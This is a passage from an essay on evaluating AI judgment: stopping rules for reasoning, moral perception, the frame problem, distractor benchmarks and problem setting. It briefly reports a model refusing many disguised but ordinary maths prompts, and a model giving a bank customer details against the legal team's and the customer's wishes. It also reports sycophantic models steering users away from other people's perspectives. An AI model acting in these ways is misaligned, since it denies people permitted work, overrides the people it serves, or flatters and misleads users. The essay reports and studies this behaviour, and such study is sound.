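A system can also learn when to stop and then do so by habit, without calculating anything. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), which applies the value of computation to language models, contrasts a driver avoiding a sudden obstacle with someone choosing investments for retirement. The driver cannot calculate whether it is worth thinking before braking. Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a simple controller that decides how much computation each case gets can save more computation than it uses. For example,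 Boppana and colleagues stopped a model once their probe predicted its answer with high confidence. The model wrote 80% less on the recall questions and 30% less on the science questions, with similar accuracy. They had trained the probe only on the recall questions, so the habit carried over to at least one new kind of problem.

### Too much thinking and too little

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well six open reasoning models stop reasoning on their own. They cut each line of reasoning at many points, had the model answer 16 times from each point, and found where its accuracy first peaked.

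| Questions | Share of thinking after the peak | Accuracy lost by finishing (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 57% | 4.9 |
| Mixed maths (MATH500) | 79% | 1.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 61% | 17.0 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 60% | 12.4 |
| Average | 64% | 9.0 |

Models wasted the most thinking on mixed maths, where it did the least harm, so waste and harm are separate problems. Guan and colleagues probably exaggerate the losses somewhat, because they compare accuracy at the end of the reasoning with accuracy at its best point. That difference cannot be negative, so a model whose accuracy only varied at random would still seem to lose accuracy by finishing its reasoning. Finding the best point also requires the answer key, which a model does not have in ordinary use.

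*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) examined five models that reason about images. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised their accuracy by almost 10 points on average. The models reached a right answer and then abandoned it on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of free-form questions, mostly because their logic drifted or they reinterpreted the picture. Simply ending the reasoning earlier cut the harmless extra reasoning by up to half but did not prevent these losses. One limitation is that a model wavering between two answers gets credit the first time it lands on the right one. Caldarella and colleagues reply that random wavering should cause at least as many losses on multiple-choice questions as on free-form ones, but it caused fewer.

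Models can also think too little. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues on "underthinking", in which a model abandons lines of reasoning too soon. Wrong responses used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched between thoughts 418% more often. Hard questions probably cause both mistakes and long responses, so the switching may not have caused the errors. But a very long response can evidently still fail to follow any idea far enough, and limiting its length would not help with that.

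Longer reasoning does not always reduce accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which it does, but the researchers had to design those tasks specially. On standard arithmetic tests, models stayed accurate when they reasoned for longer.

### Whether stopping well is a fourth part

For questions with known answers, researchers can measure how well a model decides when to stop thinking separately from how well it answers. Guan and colleagues calculate the best accuracy that each kind of stopping rule could achieve for a given amount of thinking, and score real methods against it. The methods they tested fell well short of that limit.

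But their benchmark treats every question as equally important and counts every token the same. The length correction in MoReBench has the same limitation. Chiu and colleagues multiply a model's average score by 1,000 and divide by its average response length in characters. A model that writes at length about the friend's unappealing meal and briefly about the children's medicine gets the same correction as one that does the reverse.

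Testers could improve on this by telling the system how much harm a mistake or a delay would do, then checking whether it thinks longer when mistakes are more harmful and less when time is short. The experiments described above do not vary the stakes, but future ones could. If testers set the stakes, as users set the thresholds in forecasting, knowing when to stop could be a fourth measurable part of judgment.

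Some thinking is worthwhile even though it could not change the choice. A judge who is nearly certain of a verdict still hears the defence, partly because the defendant is entitled to a hearing. The formula could include that entitlement as a benefit, but someone would first have to recognise it. Someone also has to identify the options. The model that Hay and colleagues use starts from fixed lists of options and things to think about, and people asking for advice rarely provide either.

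They rarely state the stakes either. In the house case, a system that sees its task as writing a persuasive letter will soon have a good draft, and thinking more about the wording would add little. Thinking more about whether to write the letter at all could help a great deal, but the system would first have to notice how much the father stands to lose. A test that judged only the letter would give the system full marks for stopping early.

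## Seeing which consideration matters most

Someone who deliberates carefully about everything she has in mind will still decide badly if she has overlooked what matters most, or noticed it and given it no more thought than the rest. Philosophers call the ability to notice what matters moral perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* quotes Aristotle's line that "judgment depends on perception", and the Jubilee group counts moral perception among the four functions of practical wisdom.

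### Murdoch, McDowell and Blum

Iris Murdoch's essay "The Idea of Perfection" describes a mother-in-law, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but silly and unpolished, yet always behaves beautifully towards her. Then M wonders whether she is being snobbish and narrow-minded, and begins to pay D careful and just attention. D's manner, which had seemed vulgar, gradually comes to seem refreshingly simple. M has not learned any new facts about D and treats her exactly as before, so an observer who scored M's behaviour would find no change. Murdoch thinks M has nevertheless done something morally important. The example also shows why a list of facts can mislead, since a word like "vulgar" is already a judgement.

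In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), John McDowell describes virtue as a reliable sensitivity to what a situation requires, which he compares to perception. Suppose someone on the way to a party hears that a friend is in trouble and wants comforting. They might weigh the fun of the party against the friend's need and correctly decide to visit the friend. On McDowell's view, a kind person would see the friend's need as the reason to act and would not count the party as a competing reason. Seeing the situation properly therefore includes seeing how much each thing matters. McDowell doubts that anyone could write this sensitivity down as rules.

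Lawrence Blum separates seeing a situation, recognising its moral features and judging what to do. In one of his examples, two people are sitting on a train near a woman who is standing with heavy shopping bags. Both see her, but only one notices that she is uncomfortable. That person still has to judge whether to offer her a seat, a question the other never considers. In *Moral perception and particularity* (1994), Blum argues that good reasoning, impartial use of principles and skilful deliberation may all be useless to a person who does not see moral situations accurately.

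Moral perception may itself have parts. *Mistakes We Make* (2002) argues that accurate perception needs moral principles, moral concepts and skills for supplying context. For instance, someone without the concept of condescension would probably have trouble noticing it.

### Why a complete list is not enough

Suppose two AI systems answer the daughter in the house case, and both list the father's safety, his wish to stay, his dementia, her exhaustion, the cost of care and Friday's deadline. One then drafts the letter, while the other points out that nobody has asked the father about the offer and suggests talking to him before anyone writes to him. Both would get the same mark on a rubric that checked for the six considerations.

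A rubric writer could add a criterion for the missing step, but only after seeing that it mattered, and the next case would need a different one. MoReBench weights its criteria, but that does not solve the problem. If a response can meet a criterion just by mentioning a consideration, a passing mention gets the same credit as a recommendation built around it.

AI systems are already good at listing considerations. When Zhu and Lazar had models write rubrics, three large models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, and four small models covered 81% to 86%. A test of listing considerations therefore hardly distinguishes small models from large ones.

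Models also listed many considerations that the philosophers left out. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 considerations that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's. But 45% of the models' extra considerations were about how to frame or reason about the problem, such as separating facts from assumptions, compared with 21% of the philosophers'. Specific harms and benefits made up 15% of the models' extra considerations and 36% of the philosophers'. Separating facts from assumptions is sensible in almost any dilemma, so recommending it is weak evidence that a model has seen what is distinctive about a particular one.

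Sycophancy also affects what a system mentions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared a sycophantic model with a non-sycophantic one in conversations about personal conflicts. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often and was much less likely to prompt the user to consider that person's perspective. A model did the counting, and experts checked its labels. A tester could use such a count to detect this common omission, but the count would not measure how much weight the system gave the other person.

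### Whether perception is just fast inference

A sceptic could say that moral perception is just fast inference. A doctor who sees at a glance that a patient is frightened has learned from thousands of patients which signs go with fear, and she draws the conclusion too quickly to notice the steps. If the sceptic is right, testers can score the conclusions of moral perception in the same way as any others.

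*Moral Perception Defended* (Audi, 2015) answers the first part of this by comparing moral perception with the perception of emotion. We can see that someone is angry on the basis of his red face, without first noting that his face is red and inferring from this that he is angry.

This reply doesn't rule out scoring moral perception. Eyesight isn't inference either, but opticians can test it by asking people to read letters from a chart. The test works because the optician already knows the letters.

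A better reply is that tests of inference usually supply the premises and check whether the conclusion follows, whereas perception provides the premises. M may have reasoned well from the belief that D was vulgar. A tester would already have to see D justly to mark that belief wrong. So whether perception is fast inference matters less than whether testers have an independent standard for checking it, like an optician's chart.

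### Finding what matters among irrelevant details

Most tests of moral judgment in AI use ready-made cases, so the model doesn't have to work out for itself which considerations matter. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and found only one that gave models a raw stream of information, using text adventure games. It compares using ready-made cases to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%.

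*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) explains how writers show readers which details matter. They leave out details with no obvious moral importance, such as the weather and the furniture, use loaded verbs such as "steal", and end with a choice between two options. Readers also expect a short story to mention only what matters, so they can assume every detail is relevant.

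Kilov and colleagues tested six models, first on 12 published cases of this kind and then on 12 new ones. For the new cases, they took realistic stories, removed the morally loaded language and put the relevant features among irrelevant details. Models and people listed the features that mattered, divided 100 points between them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Almost 600 members of the public in each experiment then compared pairs of answers without being experts themselves. Converted from the published estimates, these are the chances that an assessor would prefer the model's answer to a layperson's on identifying what mattered:

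| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Weighting followed a similar pattern. Three models beat the laypeople on the published cases, and none did on the new ones, where Claude and Gemini did worse than the laypeople. But no model differed clearly from the laypeople in giving reasons or reaching conclusions on the new cases. This is some evidence that noticing and weighting can fail separately from the rest of moral reasoning.

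The differences are small, though, and the new cases differed from the old ones in several ways, including that models could not have seen the new ones in training. The laypeople also had an advantage, because Kilov and colleagues used only the best human answer to each case. Professional philosophers did no better than laypeople, which could mean that training in philosophy doesn't help or that the assessors could not recognise when it did. On average, 73% of assessors agreed with the majority about a given comparison, compared with about 64% if they had all chosen at random.

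### Stable lists and unstable choices

Later results on listing are better. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would list the same features after an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat was added to a case. It used 1,000 cases and eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With this noise, the models often listed more or fewer features, but the content changed little. On a similarity scale where identical lists score 1, the lists for the clean and noisy versions averaged 0.80 to 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases.

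This is good evidence that noise no longer disrupts the lists of strong models, but it doesn't show whether they recognize what matters most. The researchers matched each feature with the closest one on the other list and averaged the results. If nine of ten features match at 0.86 and the decisive one is missing, so that its closest match is only 0.60, the average is still 0.83. They also preferred cases with a lot of moral vocabulary, which brings back some of the highlighting that the 2025 experiments had removed. As Kilov and colleagues say, a model that gave the same generic list every time would get a perfect score.

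Tests of what models choose are less reassuring. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories about topics such as picnics and foul smells before moral questions. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories cut the chance that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the moral action by over 30% on average. Pleasant and neutral stories lowered it too, so this very small model may handle extra text badly. GPT-4.1, the only large model they tested, was much less affected.

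Large models can still be very sensitive to wording. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model detects a chemical leak and has to decide whether to intervene or wait for legal review. In another, it can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a bank customer wants a direct answer about data policies, but the model should preferably send a link. The researchers wrote five versions of each situation with the same facts and numbers, and ran each version 100 times. Eight of the nine models had at least one job where the rate of a given action differed by more than 50 percentage points between versions.

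Three of these models had also taken the noise test, where their lists were stable. GPT-5.4's choices differed by up to 97 points between two versions of the same situation, GLM 5.1's by up to 86 and Qwen 3.6 Plus's by up to 55. The two tests used different cases, so they can't be compared directly, but the results suggest that a model with a stable list can still make unstable choices. Some of the instability may be harmless. Libert and colleagues deliberately wrote dilemmas with two defensible answers, and a system that finds the options almost equally good could switch between them for trivial reasons.

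That excuse does not work for the versions with added information that settled the matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always told the bank's customer the details directly. It sometimes insisted on this even after the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. In the same job, GPT-5.4 got every settled case right but was erratic in the ambiguous ones.

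### Answering for the right reasons

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities proposed tests of whether a model answers for the right reasons. They distinguish moral performance, giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving those answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate (UAB Reporter, 2026, a news site of one co-author's university). A model trained on most of the internet can give a good answer by repeating someone else's.

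The proposal therefore calls for questions that models have not seen, and for systematically changing the details of each one. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, and it is no better on a Monday than on a Tuesday. A competent model's answer should depend on the party but not the day. Testers should also vary the format, because researchers have found that models sometimes give opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes a stronger sense of "moral competence", reserved for agents capable of responsibility and concern for others, which current models lack and which changing the details does not test for.

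Researchers can also look for a model's reasons in its internal activity. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) identifies attention heads that influence moral answers in each of 14 open models. Attention heads are components that carry information forward from earlier words. Copying a head's output from one version of a prompt into another changed the answer. These heads might respond to particular cue words, or to judgments of any kind, including ones about etiquette or good taste. To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers wrote 282 further pairs of prompts, some moral, some about other standards and some descriptive.

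### What the answer key would contain

Comparing how a model and a panel of experts each divide 100 points between the considerations in a case would probably not test salience well when the case is hard. The assessors in the 2025 experiments agreed only moderately, and Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so there is no correct set of weights to copy. They would instead ask whether a verdict falls within an acceptable range and comes with adequate reasons.

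A more promising key would record which changes to a case ought to change the advice. Testers would write two kinds of pairs. In one, the two versions differ in a decisive fact, which the text mentions without emphasis, and in the other they differ only in an irrelevant detail. A simple score would be

salience score = share of decisive changes that correctly change the advice − share of irrelevant changes that change it

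A system that always gives the same advice scores 0, which fixes the problem with generic lists. A system that changes its advice in 80% of the decisive pairs and 30% of the irrelevant ones scores 0.5. Nobody has to assign weights to the considerations to write the answer key, and people who disagree about hard cases can often agree that a fact settles an easy one. Libert and colleagues counted a case as settled only when everyone affected preferred the same option and the relevant authorities allowed it.

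With this kind of key, salience could be a fourth target. A test of it would probably measure something that tests of deliberation miss, since the Short Phronesis Measure found that people's ability to identify virtues had almost no relation to their ability to deliberate. Under the floor claim, the target is clearly worth adding, because an adviser that overlooks decisive facts is dangerous however well it reasons.

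The proxy claim is weaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 on the chemical leak but 0.21 on the bank's data policies, on a measure that combines consistency with getting the settled cases right, so a good result in one area may be a poor guide to performance in another. Training on such a score could also distort it. Libert and colleagues warn that optimising their score might push models towards rigid rules with explicit exceptions, and they recommend using it as a check rather than a reward.

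The pairs also cover only cases in which a changed fact should change the advice. They could not detect the change in M, because the facts about D stayed the same while M learned to see her justly.

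## Deciding what is relevant at all

A test of moral perception gives the model a case to read, and even a case full of irrelevant details leaves out almost everything that was true at the time. Someone who has to act gets no such summary, so they have to decide which facts to consider before judging how much each one matters. AI researchers ran into this difficulty when they tried to write common sense down in logic, and called it the frame problem.

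### Writing down what does not change

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in logic so that a program could deduce their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simple example. A program has two rules: an object has a new colour after someone paints it, and a new position after someone moves it. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The program can deduce that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because it has no rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

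A programmer could add that rule, and another saying that painting an object leaves it where it is. But most actions leave most things unchanged, so a program with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of these "frame axioms". With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 rules about what stays the same.

A better solution is to assume by default that things stay as they are unless there is evidence that an action changed them. Classical logic can't express this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion, and a default has to give way to exceptions, such as moving the object into a pot of paint. Researchers therefore developed logics in which new information can cancel old conclusions. This was hard. In a well-known puzzle from 1987, for example, someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots. The obvious way to write this in logic allowed the conclusion that the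 gun unloaded itself during the wait and the victim lived, because that story contains no more changes than the one in which the gun stays loaded and the victim dies. Murray Shanahan, who worked on these logics, now describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved" in the encyclopedia entry.

### Dennett's robots

Philosophers saw a wider problem, which Daniel Dennett illustrated in a 1984 essay with a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, knowing that the bomb is on it too but failing to work out that the bomb will come along. Its designers' second robot deduces the side effects of its actions, but the bomb explodes just after the robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Their third robot can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room doing nothing because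 it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found to be irrelevant.

Checking each fact for relevance fails partly because it takes too long. A robot that had a million beliefs and took a millisecond to check each one would need about 17 minutes before every action. Facts also matter in combination, as when the battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, and checking every pair would take about 16 years.

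Even a much faster robot would need a standard for what is relevant. If it takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is clear. So the robot has to recognise its context before it can determine what is relevant, and it can recognise the context only by picking out relevant features. Hubert Dreyfus concluded that this leads to an endless regress of contexts.

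Programmers usually settle for what Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy: update the facts the action directly concerns and leave the rest alone. This takes little computation, but a program that moves a cup can miss that the spoon in it moved too. McDermott pointed out that people also overlook things. Jerry Fodor replied that human mistakes don't explain how to decide what to consider, and he thought nobody could settle that in advance, because anything might turn out to bear on anything else. Fast lookup doesn't help, because although a search engine finds every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, someone first has to think of searching for those words.

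### Relevance realization

The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke uses the term relevance realization for the ability to home in on what matters without examining everything else. In his lecture series *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, he hopes it will help explain wisdom. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024), which Vervaeke co-wrote, argues that every living thing has this ability, even bacteria, and that no algorithm could fully reproduce it.

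The argument starts from a distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a game of chess, the goal and the options are fixed. Organisms live in a large world, where signals are ambiguous and many situations are new. Rules of thumb can shorten a search, but only once the agent has a goal, a set of options and a reason to think that the rule suits the situation. Seeing that a situation resembles earlier ones already requires knowing which features matter, so rules of thumb depend on the ability they were meant to explain, which is judging what is relevant.

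Nobody could list the relevant features, because situations have endlessly many features and the ones that matter share no common property. Jaeger and colleagues compare relevance to evolutionary fitness. No trait makes an animal fit in every environment, so a theory of fitness has to describe a process, and a theory of relevance has to do the same.

Vervaeke proposes that agents decide what is relevant through opponent processing. An agent has opposing strategies, such as focusing and spreading its attention, or using a familiar method and exploring new ones, and it keeps shifting effort between them as it learns what works. Someone who has lost their keys might search the hall table thoroughly, then stop and think back over the whole day, then search the car, without ever classifying every object in the house as relevant or irrelevant.

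A programmer could write something like this, and Jaeger and colleagues accept that this part of the theory is still computational. Their case against algorithms depends more on goals. A fact is relevant to an agent if it helps or hinders something the agent wants. Living things have goals of their own because they must keep rebuilding themselves or die, whereas a program has only the goals its designers gave it. They also argue that an algorithm that chooses what to search through would need another search to make that choice, and so on.

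The regress is a problem for a program that calculates its own limits every time it acts. A trained system doesn't have to do this, because training has already made it respond to some things and not to others, much as evolution did for animals. Its trainers still supplied the goal, as Jaeger and colleagues would point out, but an adviser is supposed to serve someone else's goals. They also accept that algorithms can imitate relevance realization and deny only that algorithms can capture it completely. It is hard to see what an AI system could do that would count against that denial.

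### Whether there is still a general problem

In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) calls the philosophers' wider objections "merely superficially related" to the original frame problem. He has a point about the name, since a logic in which a painted object stays blue gives no method for ignoring the colour of the walls, but the wider objections may still be right.

A more serious reply is that the wider problem assumes a mind in which a central program has to search a store of sentences. Shanahan and Bernard Baars (2005) proposed a different design, in which many specialised processes work in parallel and each responds to whatever concerns it. A shared "global workspace" then combines their contributions one step at a time, so no single process has to survey everything.

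Language models avoid the central search in another way. Their attention heads give every earlier word a weight and pass on a weighted mixture. Training determines how they set the weights, so nobody had to define relevance. The model still processes everything in its input, but it does so in parallel, at a cost that companies can afford. This seems a good answer to the problem of how much computation the search takes. However, *Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that the difficulty returns as a "prediction frame problem", because a trained model is limited to the data and symbols it was built with while people keep using words in new contexts.

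Experiments can test whether the learned weights pick out the right things. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) gives models the frame problem as a written question, but whoever writes the question has already left out nearly everything. Most researchers instead add material that the model should ignore.

### Tests with irrelevant facts

Early tests found that models were bad at ignoring irrelevant information. In 2023 Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school maths problems, and according to *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025), models then failed many problems they could otherwise solve. The GSM-NoOp test in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a paper by Apple researchers, added a clause that looked relevant but wasn't, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. The paper took this as a sign that models copy reasoning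 steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) argues instead that the models were mostly using information they had some reason to think the questioner wanted them to use. Apple never released the questions, so the new study had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 similar clauses. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in the original test. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were irrelevant and kept 117. On those, accuracy fell by at most two points, which could have been due to chance. This was true even of GPT-4o, whose accuracy had fallen from 95% to 63% in the original test.

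The filter may have been too lenient on the models, though. It rejected a clause saying that bags "used to contain 8 kgs each" last season, which a careful reader would ignore in a question about this season. Claude Opus 4.6 also audited the clauses, and the two auditors, both strong models, often disagreed about what was irrelevant, even in school arithmetic. One kept 12% of the clauses and the other kept 36%.

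*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines how an irrelevant remark makes older open models less accurate. Putting "Computers are useful" in front of "The capital of Germany is" lowered the score for "Berlin" enough to cut its odds against an unaffected rival word by about two thirds. This happened mainly because some attention heads shifted towards the remark and passed on less information from the question. Stopping about ten heads from reading the irrelevant text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks and mostly preserved the benefit of helpful text.

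*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) traces NoOp failures in Llama-3.3-70B to the stage where the model plans which operations to use, before it fills in the numbers and calculates. Amplifying some of the attention heads involved fixed about half of the failures. But disabling these heads ruined the model's performance on problems it normally solved, so in this model the ability to ignore a clause doesn't seem separate from the ability to plan.

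Distractors that resemble the question are harder to ignore. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested models from 2025 on 11 sets of tasks, adding a random document, an unrelated chat or a passage written to look relevant. These are some of the average scores:

| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Unrelated chat | Passage that looks relevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
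| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

These are harmonic means, which give extra weight to a model's worst tasks. With ordinary averages, Gemini's loss in the last column is 29% instead of 38%. The loss also depended on the task. Gemini's score fell only from 88 to 83 on competition maths, but from 84 to 33 on questions that require combining several documents.

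Accuracy fell when the models reasoned at greater length about noisy inputs. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found a similar problem with pictures, where models trained to reason generally mentioned irrelevant details more often than the models they were based on. When the reasoning models got the answer wrong, they had often treated such a detail as evidence.

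Newer models do better. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) disguised competition maths problems in 13 ways, such as interleaving two problems word by word and asking for the answer to one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro coped well, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, and open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Open models also did worse on a problem right after solving several unrelated ones, so a model's own earlier reasoning can distract it.

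*Procedure without Judgment* (2026) tests more directly whether models can identify what matters, by having them name the smallest set of features that settles a decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 named exactly the right set 58% of the time, and when it was wrong, it usually included one feature too many. Telling it to drop any feature whose removal left the decision unchanged raised its score to 75%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 50%, but 55 of its 120 answers were in the wrong format and scored zero. It was right on about nine in ten of the rest.

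### Long documents

A long document tests whether a model can ignore distractors, because most of the text is irrelevant to any particular question. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 models' scores on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens with their scores on inputs of up to a million. Scores fell by 24% on average, with losses ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. Some of this loss came from the testers cutting the middle out of any text too long for a model, rather than from a failure to select what was relevant. Retrieval scores fell most. GPT-5.2's fell from 88 to 47, while its score for learning from examples in the text stayed near 98.

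Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, asked models to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order in a list of about 26,000 random words. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 97% of the time. When the list also contained eight decoys, each with two words swapped, its success rate fell to 1%. When the same decoys were grouped near the right answer, its success rate was 98%. GPT-5.4's success rates in the same three conditions were 62%, 0% and 70%.

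This test shows what happens when a system has to check everything, not whether it can tell what is relevant, since the models were told exactly what to look for. Most failures happened because the models ran out of the 16,000 tokens allowed for the answer, much as Dennett's last robot ran out of time. A larger allowance helped GPT-5.4, but it never did as well on the harder versions as on the plain one.

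### What the three targets take for granted

A system can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring relevant facts, like the adviser who gave every patient on the ward the same 20% chance of falling. Proper scoring rules do reward using relevant facts, but only on questions that someone has thought to ask.

Intellectual humility requires knowing which gaps in one's knowledge matter. There are countless things a system doesn't know about any user, and listing them all would be useless. Tests of whether models ask for a missing detail avoid this difficulty, because the tester has removed a detail that plainly matters. Longer text can also make models less humble. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that with longer documents, most models invented more answers about things the documents never mentioned. GLM 4.5 Air's rate of invented answers rose from 3% to 12%.

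Before an adviser can weigh considerations, it has to work out which ones are relevant. A rubric lists considerations that its writer has already selected, and the formula for the value of further thought also starts from a list of things to think about. In the house case, suppose the daughter pasted in a year of family emails, and one mentioned that her father had given his sister legal authority over his property. Her request doesn't point to that email, but it might mean she is trying to persuade the wrong person. An adviser that missed it could weigh everything else carefully and still give her bad advice.

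### Whether relevance needs a target of its own

One could reply that relevance needs no separate training, because any broad skill includes it. Someone who learns to solve maths problems learns which numbers to use, and a doctor who learns to diagnose learns which symptoms to ask about. The strongest general models now ignore most plainly irrelevant facts, which fits this view.

General skill doesn't guarantee that a model can tell what is relevant. Gemini 2.5 Pro was well ahead of gpt-oss-120b on clean tasks but slightly behind it when an added passage looked relevant. In ATLAS, GPT-5.2 fell from fourth place to eighth when the ranking included the longest inputs.

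Lee, Jo and their co-authors tested the reply more directly by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, in two ways. One rewarded only correct answers, and the other also rewarded picking out the helpful information. The extra reward raised the average score from 39.2 to 40.8 with unrelated chats and from 31.5 to 33.4 with passages that looked relevant. The gain was larger with random documents, from 38.1 to about 45. (They report an average of 55.5, but the 11 scores they list average 44.6.) So training on answers alone taught the model some ability to select information, and rewarding selection added a little more. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) found that training on problems with difficult distractors also helped, which suggests that the right practice problems can teach much of this skill without a separate reward for it.

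This reply is probably right about tasks where the answer shows whether the system used the right facts. Advice rarely provides that feedback. If an adviser never mentions the sister's legal authority, the daughter may never find out that it mattered, and a rating she gives the next day will not reflect it. Training on such ratings would do little to teach a system to look for facts nobody pointed out.

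If the ability to find what is relevant comes from broad skill, developers can leave it off their list of targets, but good judgment still requires more than calibration, intellectual humility and good deliberation. A narrow system trained on those three alone could do well on all of them whenever someone else had chosen the facts, but it might not be able to choose them itself.

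## Choosing the right question

Whether a fact is relevant depends on the question it is meant to help answer, so formulating the problem comes before deliberation. In nearly all the tests described so far, the tester or the user does this step.

Donald Schön, who studied how architects, engineers and other professionals think, called this step problem setting in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983). He argued that professionals usually face confusing situations rather than ready-made problems, and have to decide what to attend to and what would count as an improvement. Engineers can use standard techniques to build a road once they know which one to build, but deciding which road to build, or whether to build one, involves money, politics and the neighbourhood in its path, and no engineering technique settles how these fit together.

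In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called some problems "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil. A tame problem, such as an equation, has a fixed statement and a recognisable solution, but a wicked problem has no definitive statement because any description of it already favours a type of solution. People blame street crime on too few police, too many guns or too little opportunity, and each explanation suggests a different remedy. There is also no final test of a remedy, since its consequences keep spreading, and nobody can try again from the same starting point.

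In 1957, the statistician Allyn Kimball defined an "error of the third kind" as giving the right answer to the wrong problem. The first and second kinds are false alarms and misses. Kimball was writing about consultants who analyse a client's data correctly without finding out what the client needs. Checking the analysis won't reveal the mistake, because the analysis is correct.

In the house case, accurate odds, questions about what the father cares about and a comparison of five drafts would all make the letter more persuasive, even though nobody should send it. None of them would lead anyone to ask how he could take part in the decision.

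This is a problem even for the floor claim, because when the question is a bad one, skill in answering it can do harm.

### Watching artists look for a problem

The best-known attempt to measure this ability in people is Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's *The Creative Vision* (1976). In the 1960s they invited 31 male students at an art school in Chicago, one at a time, into a studio with 27 objects on a table. Each student chose some objects, arranged them on a second table and drew a still life. Nobody told him what the drawing should be about, so he had to find a problem before he could solve it.

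The researchers recorded what each student did before drawing, including how many objects he handled, how closely he examined them and how unusual his choices were. They also noted whether he kept changing the arrangement or the drawing after he began. Established artists and critics then rated the drawings. Students who had explored more tended to produce drawings that the experts found more original but not noticeably better crafted. This suggests that finding a problem and executing a solution are partly separate abilities.

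About seven years later, the students' problem-finding scores correlated at roughly 0.3 with their success as artists, which the researchers judged from exhibitions, galleries and reputation. A follow-up about 18 years after the experiment still found a positive relationship. A correlation of 0.3 is impressive for a few minutes' observation, but it leaves about nine tenths of the differences in success unexplained. With only 31 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.6.

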